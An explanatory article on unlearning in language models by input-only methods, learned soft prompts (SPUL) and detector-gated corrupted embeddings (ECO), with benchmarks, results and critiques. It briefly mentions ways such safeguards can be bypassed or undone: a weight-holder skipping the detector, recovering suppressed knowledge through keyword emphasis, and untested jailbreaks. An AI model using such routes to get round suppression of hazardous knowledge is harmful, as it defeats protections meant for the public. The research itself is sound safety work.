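# Unlearning in language models through learned soft prompts and corrupted input embeddings

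## What it means to unlearn without changing the weights

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though part of its training data had never existed. Privacy law first motivated this work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete the data it holds on them, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it after the files are deleted. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, people may also want to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

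Deleting the data and training again from scratch is guaranteed to remove the data's influence. *Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) treats this as the trivial solution and adds that for large models it may take too many resources to be practical, especially when deletion requests can arrive at any time. Less demanding methods are hard to find because of how training changes a model's weights, the numbers that it adjusts. A language model has billions of them, and under many popular learning algorithms every training example potentially affects every weight, so there is no single place to erase an example's influence.

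Researchers describe the task with two sets of data and two models. The forget set holds the examples that should no longer influence the model's answers. The retain set holds the rest of the training data, on which the model should keep answering as before. The original model is trained on both sets, and the retained model is trained on the retain set alone. Good unlearning should make the original model behave like the retained one. In practice nobody has a retained model, since anyone who had one could use it instead of unlearning. Experimenters train one at small scale for comparison.

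Suppose the forget set contained the biography of an obscure novelist. A retained model asked about her would usually produce a fluent guess, and the guess would usually be wrong. There would be no particular reason to expect a refusal.

### Where the input can change

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights, but two methods from 2024 change only its input. Following a query through the model shows where they act.

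When a user asks a language model "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, called its token embedding, so a query of $n$ tokens becomes a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The later layers compute only with this table. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

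The later layers can process any vectors of the right length, including vectors that match no word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used this to adapt a model to new tasks without changing its weights. They trained a few artificial vectors, called a "soft prompt", by the same gradient-based procedure that normally trains weights. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes the resulting input as a table with $k$ trained rows above the query's $l$ rows, so the model processes $k + l$ rows.

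Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the same device to forgetting. Their method, SPUL, puts 10 to 50 trained vectors in front of every query, and these steer the model towards a generic answer when the query resembles the forget set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, proposed ECO, which adds no rows. A separate classifier, the detector, picks out queries about the forgotten material, and ECO then distorts those queries' own vectors before the model processes them. Writing $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the query's token embeddings, the two changes are:

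$$\text{SPUL:}\quad (e_1, \dots, e_n) \;\to\; (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p, e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

$$\text{ECO:}\quad (e_1, \dots, e_n) \;\to\; (\tilde e_1, \dots, \tilde e_n)$$

Here $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$ are the trained vectors and $\tilde e_i$ is the corrupted version of $e_i$. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so removing the trained vectors or the detector restores the original model's answers.

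### Output-space unlearning

If the weights stay the same, any claim of unlearning has to rest on the model's outputs. Baumhauer and colleagues distinguished strong from weak unlearning for classification models, and defined both in terms of distributions because training involves chance. Strong unlearning requires the distribution over unlearned models to equal the distribution over models retrained without the data. Weak unlearning requires only that the distributions of the models' outputs match, so strong unlearning implies weak. They proposed the weak definition because the strong one may be out of reach for now, given how little is known about how neural networks represent knowledge internally.

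Liu and colleagues adopt the weak version, here called output-space unlearning, and relax it further. They choose a set of non-negative metrics $m_1, \dots, m_K$, such as accuracy or similarity to a reference text, and require for each one that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[m_i(h(x;\theta_u))\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[m_i(h(x;\theta_r))\right]} \approx 1$$

Here $h(x;\theta)$ is the output for query $x$, $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, and $\theta_r$ is the retained model. With ECO, the "unlearned model" is the original weights running on altered embeddings. The ratio has to be near 1 separately for queries from the forget set, queries from the retain set, and general queries that played no part in the unlearning.

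For example, before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, answers 64.2% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly. If a retained model would score 25%, the ratio of the two scores starts at about 2.6, and unlearning has to bring it down to 1. On general exam questions, where a retained model should do about as well as the original, the ratio starts near 1 and has to stay there.

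This is a good deal looser than what Baumhauer and colleagues wrote down. Two models can have the same average accuracy while getting different questions right, and the formula would not separate them. The definition is only as strict as the list of metrics that goes into it. It does have one sharp consequence, which Liu and colleagues draw themselves: a stock refusal fails, because a retained model would hardly ever produce one. (Their stated goal for questions about private individuals is more relaxed, and accepts either a wrong answer or a refusal.)

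This approach depends on users not having the model's weights. Liu and colleagues assume that users reach the model through a chat window or a programming interface and receive only completions or, at most, the logits of the output tokens. This assumption fits a commercial model on its owner's servers reasonably well, but it doesn't fit a model that anyone can download, and Liu and colleagues concede that a person with the weights could bypass the detector. Researchers also dispute whether a match in outputs counts as "unlearning", and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists the definition of unlearning among the field's fundamental challenges.

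### Why leave the weights alone

Leaving the weights unchanged was appealing partly because it reduced computation. The usual way to unlearn is to fine-tune the model, training it a little further with an objective that pushes it away from the forget set. Each step requires a gradient, which measures how the objective would change if the weights moved, and larger models require more work to compute it. Liu and colleagues note that most earlier methods had targeted models with millions to billions of weights, and they consider gradient-based unlearning impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions. They also care about delay, because a provider that discovers a leak wants it closed within hours. Bhaila and colleagues add that a single frozen model can serve several unlearning tasks, with a different soft prompt for each.

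The other part was damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested four weight-based methods on questions about invented authors. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training to make the correct answers on the forget set less likely. With a variant that also trains on retain examples, performance fell sharply on both the forgotten authors and the other invented ones. It fell less on questions about real authors and hardly at all on general facts. In many runs, the models began producing gibberish after two passes through the forget set. One answer about a writer's career plans ended with the word "running" repeated over and over.

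In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a gentler method, CUT, and saw the same pattern in closely related subjects. (Later papers compare their methods with RMU, a successor from the same group.) After CUT removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's overall score on a broad exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology score barely changed. But virology dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, and computer security from 63.0% to 50.0%. When they removed law, accuracy in jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. This is usually called knowledge entanglement. The forgotten material and related knowledge share weights, so changing the weights to remove one also affects the other.

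Later work has not solved the problem. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group examined six mainstream methods and found that they tended either to severely damage general performance or to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising keywords in the prompt. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that most existing methods trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) now treats prompt-based methods, including SPUL, as a separate family alongside fine-tuning. The 2025 result somewhat weakens the objection that input-level methods delete nothing, since changing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either.

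### The tests and what counts as passing

Liu and colleagues evaluated ECO on four kinds of task. Of these, Bhaila and colleagues used only the hazardous-knowledge questions, and they added customer reviews, film reviews and school science questions. The four ECO tasks differ most in what is used in place of the retained model.

| Task | To be forgotten | Standard for forgetting | Check on the rest |
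|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | A real retained model; high forget quality | Model utility |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Chance accuracy, 25% | Accuracy on all of MMLU |
| MMLU subsets | Economics, law or physics | Chance accuracy, 25% | Accuracy in a neighbouring subject |
| Copyrighted text | A novel or a set of news articles | The model before training on the text; small similarity gap | General utility score |

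For **TOFU**, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors are invented, no model can have been trained on them before. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model on all 200 to get the original model, and another copy without the chosen 1%, 5% or 10% to get a true retained model. TOFU's appeal is this control over what each model has learned, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for the field.

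Its central measure is the truth ratio. For each question $q$ there is a reworded correct answer $\hat a$ ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and several false ones $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_N$ in the same form ("... is Romance"). The truth ratio compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde a_i \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a_i|}\right)^{1/N}}{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}$$

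The exponents $1/|a|$ correct for length, so that a long answer doesn't look improbable merely for being long. The rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. If the correct answer gets 0.6 after the length correction and each false one gets 0.15, the ratio is 0.25, a clear sign that the model still favours the truth. A ratio around 1 means that it has no preference. (Maini and colleagues print an arithmetic mean in the numerator. Their code takes the geometric mean shown here, and Liu and colleagues checked with them that the code is right.)

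Forget quality compares the distributions of truth ratios that the unlearned and retained models produce on the forget set. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A tiny value means the models are easy to tell apart. Maini and colleagues got about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when they compared a Llama-2-7B model trained on everything with one trained without the 10% forget set. A value above the customary 0.05 means the difference is not statistically significant.

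Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The 1% forget set has only 40 questions, and a test on 40 questions will miss differences that a test on 400 would catch. Unlearning too much also lowers the score, since a model that gives the correct answer a much lower probability than the false ones differs from the retained model too.

Model utility measures how well the model retains the knowledge it was not meant to forget. It combines three measures: the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better), and ROUGE-L recall, which scores the overlap in wording with the reference answer. Each is computed on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply. If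 eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues commissioned from specialists. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them doesn't amount to publishing a manual. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter from A to D with the highest logit. Retraining a large model without the relevant text is too expensive, so the target for unlearning is the 25% accuracy of pure guessing instead of a retrained model's accuracy.

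This is a rough substitute. A model that knows ordinary biology but nothing about weapons might well beat 25% by ruling out implausible options. A score far below 25% would also be a bad sign, because a model needs some trace of the right answer to avoid it that reliably. Even so, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting and MMLU accuracy to measure what remains.

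MMLU is a broad collection of exam questions in the same four-option format. The full set tests whether a model has kept its general knowledge. Li and colleagues also built a harder test from it, in which a method must remove one subject and spare a closely related one: economics but not econometrics, law but not jurisprudence, physics but not mathematics. If the method succeeds, the model scores 25%, the level of random guessing, on the removed subject and the same as before on the related one.

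**Copyrighted text.** Here Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* or on BBC News articles from February 2024, until the models could reproduce passages. The same model before this fine-tuning serves as the retained model, after a check that it could not recite the text already. They then prompt for a passage and compare the first 256 tokens of output with the original, using four similarity scores: ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU, METEOR and BERTScore. The first three count overlapping words and phrases in different ways, and BERTScore compares the tokens' vectors. With $s_j$ for each score, the average similarity gap is

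$$\text{ASG} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|\,s_j(\text{unlearned}) - s_j(\text{retained})\,\right|$$

The retained model scores 0 by definition. Before unlearning, OLMo-7B, an open model, scored 71.2 on the news articles and 74.7 on the novel, on a 100-point scale. Nonsense output could also lower the gap, since it resembles the original no more than a guess made without having seen the text. Liu and colleagues therefore also report perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a reference model, and the share of distinct tokens in the output, which falls sharply when a model repeats itself.

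## Soft prompts trained to suppress knowledge

Prompt tuning, the technique that Lester and colleagues used to adapt a frozen model, starts from labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, traces the error in the model's answers back through every layer to the input. Training then adjusts the $p$ vectors there to make the correct labels more likely:

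$$\max_{\phi}\; \sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid \phi, x_i)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the trained vectors, $x_i$ for the token embeddings of the $i$-th text, $y_i$ for its label and $\theta$ for the weights, which stay fixed. In 2021, Lester and colleagues found that, for models with over 10 billion weights, training only $\phi$ worked about as well on classification tasks as fine-tuning. Li and Liang reported a similar result for text generation the same year with prefix tuning, a related method that also puts trained vectors in front of the text. Bhaila and colleagues built SPUL on this work, but they train the vectors to make the model fail on some examples and still answer the rest.

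### How SPUL trains its prompt

SPUL aims to break the link between a text and its label. For every forget example, the training procedure picks a random word from a short list such as "neutral", "unknown" and "none". None of these is a valid label for the task. The forgetting loss then treats the word as though it were the correct answer:

$$L_f = \sum_{x_i \,\in\, \text{forget}} -\log P_\theta(\bar y_i \mid \phi, x_i)$$

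where $\bar y_i$ is the random word. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the example adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1, so training moves the vectors towards whatever makes the generic word likely.

With this loss alone, the easiest solution would be a prompt that makes the model answer "unknown" to everything. Two further losses, both computed on the retain set, prevent that:

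$$L_r = \sum_{x_j \,\in\, \text{retain}} -\log P_\theta(y_j \mid \phi, x_j)$$

$$L_{kl} = \sum_{x_j \,\in\, \text{retain}} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid \phi, x_j)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)\big)$$

$L_r$ falls as the model gives the true label $y_j$ a higher probability. $L_{kl}$ uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the model's outputs with and without the prompt. The two losses overlap, but different outputs can minimize them. Suppose the unprompted model gives an ambiguous review a 70% chance of being positive, and positive is correct. $L_r$ keeps falling as the prompt raises that probability towards 100%, while $L_{kl}$ is lowest if it stays at 70%.

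The total loss is a weighted sum, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting how much the retain set counts:

$$L = L_f + \alpha L_r + \beta L_{kl}$$

Although SPUL's prompt is small, training it requires the labelled retain set, the forget set, and the ability to backpropagate through the model. The owner of a commercial model can do this, but a customer with only API access can't.

### One prompt for every query

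SPUL puts the same learned vectors in front of every query, whether or not it concerns the forget set, whereas ECO uses a detector to decide which queries to alter. Any difference in the model's behaviour under SPUL therefore has to come from the query. In a model such as LLaMA-2, a token's computation can't draw on later tokens, so the soft prompt's activations are the same for every query. The query's tokens draw on those activations to different degrees. Training has to find vectors that strongly affect queries resembling the forget set and barely affect the others. This is possible only if the frozen model's representations already distinguish the two groups to some extent.

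The difficulty depends on how the experimenter separates the forget set from the retain set. For SST-2, a collection of film reviews, Bhaila and colleagues picked a set of people and put every review that mentioned one of them in the forget set. This gave them 1,425 reviews to forget and 46,331 to retain. For the customer reviews on Yelp, they used an algorithm to group texts by similarity of meaning and chose some of the groups at random, which gave them 5,081 reviews to forget and 95,012 to retain. For the question-answering task, they used 900 hazardous biology questions from WMDP as the forget set and 12,679 school science questions from SciQ as the retain set.

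To see the prompt's effect inside the model, they took 500 SST-2 reviews of each label and plotted the model's last-layer outputs with t-SNE, a technique for showing long vectors in two dimensions. Without the prompt, the reviews formed a positive region and a negative region, each containing both forget and retain reviews. With the prompt, the forget reviews moved to a separate region where positive and negative were mixed, while the retain reviews stayed grouped by label. A prompt of about thirty vectors can therefore make a frozen model separate the two sets, at least when a name distinguishes them.

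Bhaila and colleagues infer that an attacker would struggle to tell from the outputs whether the model had trained on a particular forgotten review, but they didn't run such an attack. The same map suggests a different leak, because the outputs now show which group a query belongs to. Someone who gets "unknown" for reviews of one actor and "positive" or "negative" for reviews of other actors can work out whom the owner wanted the model to forget.

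The prompt also responds to the subject of a review, not just to particular training examples. On 610 reviews that were not used in training but mentioned the same people as the forget set, accuracy fell from 96.07% to 16.07%, nearly as far as on the forget set. Bhaila and colleagues want this, since they expect similar texts to be treated similarly. This suits a company that wants to suppress a topic, but it is a worse fit for a deletion request. If one customer asked for her reviews to be deleted, such a prompt would also stop the model from correctly labelling other customers' reviews on the same subject, which a model retrained without her data could still do.

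### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

To create the original model, Bhaila and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on the forget and retain sets together, so that it had something to forget. They then compared SPUL with five methods that change all the weights. One is gradient ascent, the reversed training that Maini and colleagues also tested. Random labelling trains the model to give SPUL's generic words on the forget set. Two variants of gradient ascent add a loss on the retain set. One keeps the outputs close to the original model's, and the other continues ordinary training on the correct labels. NPO+RT lowers the probability of the forget answers relative to a reference copy of the model, and also trains on the retain set.

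Each cell below gives accuracy on the retain set, then on the forget set, in per cent. SPUL should keep the first number high and lower the second.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | WMDP+SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B before fine-tuning | 37.50 / 31.79 | 89.55 / 89.29 | 47.75 / 26.78 |
| Original model | 99.89 / 99.72 | 99.31 / 99.49 | 99.74 / 98.11 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.66 / 53.93 | 66.11 / 67.90 | 99.35 / 86.89 |
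| Random labelling | 33.31 / 13.82 | 53.00 / 52.84 | 99.32 / 84.11 |
| Ascent + KL | 55.64 / 53.96 | 46.85 / 50.32 | 98.84 / 67.44 |
| Ascent + retain training | 97.17 / 13.75 | 99.23 / 79.69 | 99.42 / 27.22 |
| NPO+RT | 99.98 / 1.83 | 99.23 / 44.79 | 100.00 / 0.00 |
| SPUL | 99.15 / 12.98 | 89.74 / 55.03 | 99.38 / 5.44 |

On film reviews and science questions, SPUL sharply reduced accuracy on the forget set and lowered accuracy on the retain set by less than one point. Most of the weight-based methods did much worse. However, NPO+RT did better than SPUL on all three forget sets and kept at least as much accuracy on each retain set. Bhaila and colleagues didn't include NPO+RT in their 2024 preprint. They added it in the version published in 2025, where they claim only that SPUL comes close to NPO+RT while training far fewer parameters.

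SPUL works less well on Yelp. Retain accuracy fell from 99.31% to 89.74%, and forget accuracy fell only to 55.03%. LLaMA-2-7B had scored 89.55% on the retain reviews before any fine-tuning, so the prompt erased nearly all the accuracy gained from training on them. Bhaila and colleagues suspect that Yelp's longer and more descriptive reviews give the model extra context, which limits forgetting. The way they built the forget set probably matters too. Film reviews can be separated by whether they name the chosen actor, but groups of similar customer reviews have no such clear boundary, and SPUL relies on its prompt alone to distinguish them.

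The published version also contains a test that favours SPUL. After unlearning on WMDP and SciQ, Bhaila and colleagues tested each model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions that none of the training had used. The original model scored 61.69% and SPUL 61.95%, while NPO+RT fell to 29.18% and gradient ascent with retain training fell to 41.72%. The other three methods stayed above 60%, but they had forgotten much less. NPO+RT's accuracy had also dropped on new SciQ questions, to 84.00% against SPUL's 89.70%, and Bhaila and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted its training data. This is decent evidence that leaving the weights unchanged protects related abilities, but it is limited because ARC-Challenge questions closely resemble SciQ questions, and the retain losses had trained the prompt on thousands of those. The experiment also didn't test whether the prompted model could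 hold a conversation or write a paragraph.

### Withheld answers

SPUL's forget accuracy of 5.44% is oddly low for four-option questions. Its model answered about 49 of the 900 questions correctly, whereas blind guessing would get about 225, or 25%.

The F1 scores that Bhaila and colleagues report next to accuracy help to explain this. F1 combines recall $R$, here the share of all questions that get the correct label, with precision $P$, the share of the labels given that are correct:

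$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On the SST-2 forget set, recall is 12.98% and the reported F1 is 22.94%. If every "positive" or "negative" that the model gave had been correct, precision would be 1 and F1 would be $2 \times 0.1298 / 1.1298$, or 22.98%. The reported F1 is an average over the two labels, weighted by how common each is, but it has the same maximum. The model therefore labelled about one forgotten review in eight, almost always correctly, and answered the rest with something that wasn't a label.

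The same calculation for the hazardous questions gives about 49 correct letters, roughly a dozen wrong ones, and no letter for more than nine questions in ten. When the model did pick a letter, it was right far more often than chance. The prompt makes the model withhold most answers, but the answers it still gives reflect what it learned.

This makes the 5.44% hard to compare with other WMDP scores. The usual scoring considers only the four answer letters, so even if a model preferred the word "unknown", its answer would count as correct when the correct letter ranked first among the four. SPUL might look considerably worse under that rule, but Bhaila and colleagues don't report the score.

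On Yelp, SPUL's prompt also withheld labels from some retain reviews. An accuracy of 89.74% and an F1 of 93.43% imply that only about 2% of the retain reviews got the wrong label, while around 8% got no label because the prompt treated them as forget reviews. A detector that wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary queries would have much the same effect, but an engineer could inspect its decisions and adjust its threshold, whereas the only remedy with SPUL is to retrain the prompt.

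A model fine-tuned only on the other 95,012 Yelp reviews would almost certainly label more than 90% of the 5,081 forget reviews correctly. Bhaila and colleagues didn't train such a model, but the result is fairly easy to predict because telling praise from complaint is a general skill. LLaMA-2-7B labelled 89.29% of the forget reviews correctly before it had trained on any of them, and the original model scored 98.42% on retain-type reviews it hadn't seen. If the goal is output-space unlearning, the unlearned model should match the score of a model that never trained on the forget reviews, and a fall to 55% moves it away from that score.

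It is less clear how a retained model would do on the hazardous questions. The original model scored 26.78% on them before fine-tuning, close to guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored 62.73% on 373 other hazardous questions it hadn't seen, so it had probably learned some of this knowledge in its original training and only needed fine-tuning on the format. A retained model fine-tuned on SciQ alone might therefore beat guessing too. It would still answer with a letter, as SciQ had trained it to, and not with SPUL's "unknown", which works like the stock refusal that fails under Liu and colleagues' definition.

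Bhaila and colleagues report only one run of each experiment because of the compute required, so the variation between runs is unknown. They acknowledge that they tested only classification and multiple-choice questions, and they leave generated text to future work. They also leave open how well the method would resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) and membership inference attacks.

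### Loss weights and prompt length

Bhaila and colleagues tried every combination of three values for $\alpha$ and four for $\beta$ on SST-2, using a prompt of 30 vectors. Each cell again shows retain accuracy, then forget accuracy.

| | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 90.84 / 9.12 | 92.59 / 6.81 | 96.77 / 8.70 | 85.19 / 8.49 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 98.17 / 11.86 | 97.57 / 11.09 | 97.74 / 13.82 | 93.87 / 11.51 |
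| $\alpha = 1$ | 97.52 / 12.14 | 98.64 / 12.14 | 99.15 / 12.98 | 95.70 / 14.88 |

As expected, raising $\alpha$ makes the model retain more and forget slightly less. The KL loss should protect the retain set, but its effect is more puzzling. Moderate values of $\beta$ seem to help when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 1, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ retain accuracy was highest with no KL loss. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered retain accuracy for every value of $\alpha$, by about three to twelve points. Bhaila and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the unevenness could be noise from single runs, but three drops in the same direction look like more than that.

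The SST-2 figures in the comparison with other methods come from the setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which had the highest retain accuracy of the twelve tested. With both weights at 1, the setting Bhaila and colleagues used in their other studies, retain accuracy was 95.70%. They also tuned the learning rates of the competing methods, so the comparison isn't unfair, but someone applying SPUL to new data will probably need several runs to find the right weights.

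Prompt length mattered less. When Bhaila and colleagues varied it from 10 to 50 vectors with both weights at 1, retain accuracy hardly changed, and forgetting was best at 30 vectors. They speculate that longer prompts hold more information about the forget set but need longer training to use it. SPUL also worked on a smaller and a larger model, and it forgot better when the forget set was bigger.

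### What training costs

SPUL reduces memory use more than training time, because the gradient still has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach the prompt. On SST-2, Bhaila and colleagues measured about 1,020 seconds of GPU time per epoch (one pass through the training data) for SPUL, and about the same for every weight-based method that also uses the retain set. Gradient ascent and random labelling, which use only the forget set, take about 40 seconds.

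The number of epochs widens the gap in running time. SPUL ran for ten, which took nearly three hours. Of the weight-based methods, only NPO+RT also ran for ten. The others ran for one, because more training quickly damaged their retain accuracy. Gradient ascent with retain training therefore finished in about 17 minutes, with broadly similar results on SST-2. SPUL is just about fast enough for an owner who wants to close a leak within hours, provided that the first choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ works.

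SPUL's main advantage is that it needs less memory. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B has to store a gradient for each of 6.74 billion weights, and usually further numbers for the optimiser. SPUL stores these only for the soft prompt it trains. On their 40-gigabyte GPUs, Bhaila and colleagues could run SPUL on a 13-billion-weight model but couldn't run any of the weight-based methods on it.

Bhaila and colleagues report 1.19 million trained parameters for LLaMA-2-7B. That is about ten times too many for the method they describe, since 30 vectors of 4,096 numbers each contain only 122,880. The published version repeats the figure without explanation. The count probably includes a prompt encoder, a small auxiliary network that produces the vectors during training and that other prompt-tuning work has used. Thirty vectors plus a three-layer encoder of width 128 would have 1,192,192 parameters.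 The same design gives 604,416 for OPT-1.3B and 1,486,080 for LLaMA-2-13B, matching the reported 604 thousand and 1.49 million. If this is right, the owner can discard the encoder after training and keep only the vectors. Either way, the trained part is less than 0.02% of LLaMA-2-7B.

The prompt also adds a small overhead, because it takes up 30 positions in every query, including the great majority that are unrelated to the forget set.

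### Deleting a class by deleting its prompt

SPUL adds a prompt to suppress what the model has already learned. Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *Pre-Forgettable Models*. Their model needs a prompt to recognise something and loses that ability when the owner removes the prompt. They work with image and sound classifiers, not language models.

Each class, such as one type of blood cell, gets its own trained prompt. During training the model sees an image together with the prompt for the correct class and several prompts for other classes, in random order, and learns to give the correct label. It also sees images without the correct prompt. In that case a second loss pushes its output towards the uniform distribution $u$, in which every class is equally likely:

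$$L = L_{\text{learn}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x, \text{other prompts})\,\big\|\,u\big)$$

To forget a class, the owner deletes its prompt. This takes no further training and no access to the old data.

On BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 microscope images in eight classes, Hendrix and colleagues deleted one class at a time. Accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 10.54%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and accuracy on the others was 97.61%. Results were similar for skin lesions, abdominal scans and city sounds, although accuracy on a forgotten sound was still 19.90%, compared with 10% expected from guessing. For blood cells, the standard deviation of accuracy across forgotten classes was over 11 points, so some classes were forgotten almost completely and others weren't.

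Without the random choice of competing prompts, mean retain accuracy on the blood cells fell from 98.43% to 49.25%. LMEraser, a rival prompt-based method, reduced accuracy on forgotten classes almost to zero. This is arguably closer to how a retrained model would behave, since a classifier never trained on a class would never predict it. However, LMEraser needs ten epochs of retraining for each deletion, and its stored model grew to between 7 and 13 times the original size.

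Deleting a prompt may not remove all the knowledge associated with it. Hendrix and colleagues at one point describe the prompts as the only trainable part, but in the experiments they also train the final classifier and LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices. When they removed the adapters and kept the prompts, accuracy on blood cells dropped to 11.74%. They consider this a safeguard because a stolen prompt is useless by itself. But it also means that much of what the model learned about a class is in the adapters, which remain after the owner deletes the prompt. Anyone with a copy of the prompt could presumably put it back and recover the class.

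The design is limited as a fix for existing language models because the owner has to decide before training what might later need forgetting, and give each item its own prompt. That is feasible for eight kinds of blood cell but hard to imagine for everything a language model learns from the web.

### Learned tokens that trigger forgetting

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) also uses artificial tokens, but it changes the model's weights. The user places a pair of special tokens around whatever the model should ignore, such as the word "Paris". Ordinary models are not trained to use these tokens, so the method fine-tunes the model to ignore the marked text. This gives very fine control over a single query. But somebody has to mark the item each time, so the method cannot stop a user who wants the information.

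*UniErase* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds one new token to the vocabulary and trains its vectors so that, when the token follows a question, the model responds with a phrase such as "That's beyond my current knowledge base." The model has to produce this token itself, so the method trains an output vector as well as an input vector, whereas a soft prompt has only input vectors. This first stage leaves the existing weights unchanged, but a second stage modifies them.

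At this point nothing has been forgotten, since a normal question doesn't end with the new token. The second stage edits the weights to make the model output the token right after a forget question. In each layer of the model, a matrix $W$ turns an internal vector $k$, which depends on the question, into an output $Wk$. Yu and colleagues collect these vectors for the forget questions as the columns of a matrix $K_f$, and work out the outputs $V_f$ that would make the new token the likeliest next one. They then look for a change $\Delta$ that solves

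$$\min_{\Delta}\; \big\|(W + \Delta P)K_f - V_f\big\|^2 + \big\|\Delta P\big\|^2$$

The matrix $P$ protects the rest. It removes from the change every direction that the retained questions use, so that $\Delta P K_r = 0$, where $K_r$ holds the vectors for those questions, and their outputs stay as they were. The problem has an exact solution, so no repeated training is necessary:

$$\Delta = (V_f - WK_f)\,K_f^{\top}P\,\big(K_fK_f^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

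UniErase uses a learned token, but it also changes about 3.66% of the model's parameters, so it is a weight-editing method rather than an input-only one.

Yu and colleagues tested UniErase on 400 TOFU questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.75% to 61.89%, and their score for keeping the remaining TOFU knowledge fell from 86.34 to 82.32. Their combined score for forgetting and retention is 75.38, against 62.82 for the best of eight fine-tuning methods. (The text of the paper gives 78.38, but the component scores average to the lower number.) Removing a single question took about 12 seconds, compared with nearly three minutes for the fine-tuning methods. Two of those methods, which also train the model to say that it doesn't know, refused every question on a test of school mathematics, while UniErase refused none.

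These scores don't show whether UniErase matches a retained model. The forgetting score averages six measures, such as overlap in wording with the correct answer, but omits TOFU's comparison with a model that never saw the data. UniErase also refuses politely where a retained model would guess wrong. Yu and colleagues criticize SPUL for steering the responses without changing the parameters, and so failing to achieve "essential forgetting". Their own edit does change the parameters, but it targets the first token of the answer, not the stored fact.

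### Prompts for models that process images

Prompt-based unlearning has since spread to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, and work on language models continues with methods such as the controllable alignment prompting of *CAP* (2026). *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses trained vision prompts to make a frozen model stop recognising things in one kind of image, such as illustrations, while it still recognises them in others. Unlike SPUL, it also compares training the prompts alone with training the prompts and weights together. Training both caused severe loss of what the model was meant to keep, and training the prompts alone gave a much better balance between forgetting and retention. This agrees with SPUL's result on ARC-Challenge, although the kind of model is different and both conditions here include the prompt.

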